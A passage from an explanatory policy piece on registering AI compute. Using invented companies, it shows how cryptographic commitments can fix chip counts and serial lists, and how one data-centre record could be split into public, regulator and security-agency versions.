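The same method works for long lists. Larkfield, the invented cloud company with 40,000 chips, could turn each serial number and its location into a code, combine the codes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single code was left. The regulator would store only that last code. When an inspector picked a chip at random, Larkfield would reveal its entry and about 16 other codes, enough to prove that the entry was on the original list. Larkfield could not rewrite the list after learning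 which chips the inspector had picked, and a thief who broke into the regulator could not steal the list because it would not be stored there.

Another kind of commitment can be added up. It has the form *g*^*x* × *h*^*r*, where *x* is the chip count, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are public values from a number system in which working back to the exponents is impractical. Multiplying two companies' commitments gives

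(*g*^*x* × *h*^*r*) × (*g*^*y* × *h*^*s*) = *g*^(*x*+*y*) × *h*^(*r*+*s*)

which is a commitment to their combined count. With ten companies, a regulator could publish the total count and the total of the random numbers, and anyone could check the national figure against the ten commitments without learning any company's share.

All of these commitments fix a figure without showing that it is true. A company with 40,000 chips can commit to 21,000, so somebody still has to count the chips. Commitments also don't help a regulator that needs to know the figure now. They are most useful for detailed records that officials will rarely open, such as serial numbers.

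### One record in three versions

Birkholt shows how hard it is to write even a short public entry. Its owner has 4,000 H100s and no other site, far below the 50,500 at which a company must normally file the model form. The owner files only because it holds a leading developer's weights. The public version therefore cannot name it, because its presence on the list would tell thieves that it has those weights, even if all the other fields were blank.

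| Information | Public | Regulator | Security agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | None named | Owner, operator and developer, with emergency contacts | The same, plus contractors with access to the site |
| Location | Country only | Address and hall | Address and hall |
| Compute | One of 30 sites between 12 and 100 million TPP | 4,000 H100s, 63 million TPP, and a commitment to the serial numbers | About 4,000 H100s |
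| Customers | Nothing | The developer, which uses 3,200 chips, and any other customer above the limit | The developer |
| Valuable weights | Nothing | Yes, and whose | Yes, and whose |
| Expansion | Nothing until the new chips are running | 2,000 more chips in May | Nothing |
| Security | Nothing about this site | One serious weakness, with repair due in February | The type of weakness and the staff roles that could exploit it |

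The public can no longer check whether Birkholt's owner filed a true report, or learn from the register who is using its 5.6 megawatts. Planning records or an energy label might still tell a neighbour something about the building. To make up for what the public cannot check, an auditor from outside the regulator could read a sample of full records each year and publish how many were false, how many weaknesses were overdue for repair and what the regulator had done about them.

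The regulator can call the right company at night, check the chips against sales records and follow up on the February repair. But it cannot judge from its own files whether the repair will work, so it has to send someone to the owner's office to read the details. It also may not know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in Birkholt, if the security agency keeps that secret.

The security agency can connect such a threat to the right site and warn the people there. It would not notice 500 missing chips or a suspicious new customer, because it does not have the serial numbers or the customer list. It can ask the regulator for them in a particular case, giving a reason that goes into the access log. The request may take a few hours, but not giving the agency standing access prevents a spy inside it from quickly copying every company's customer list.
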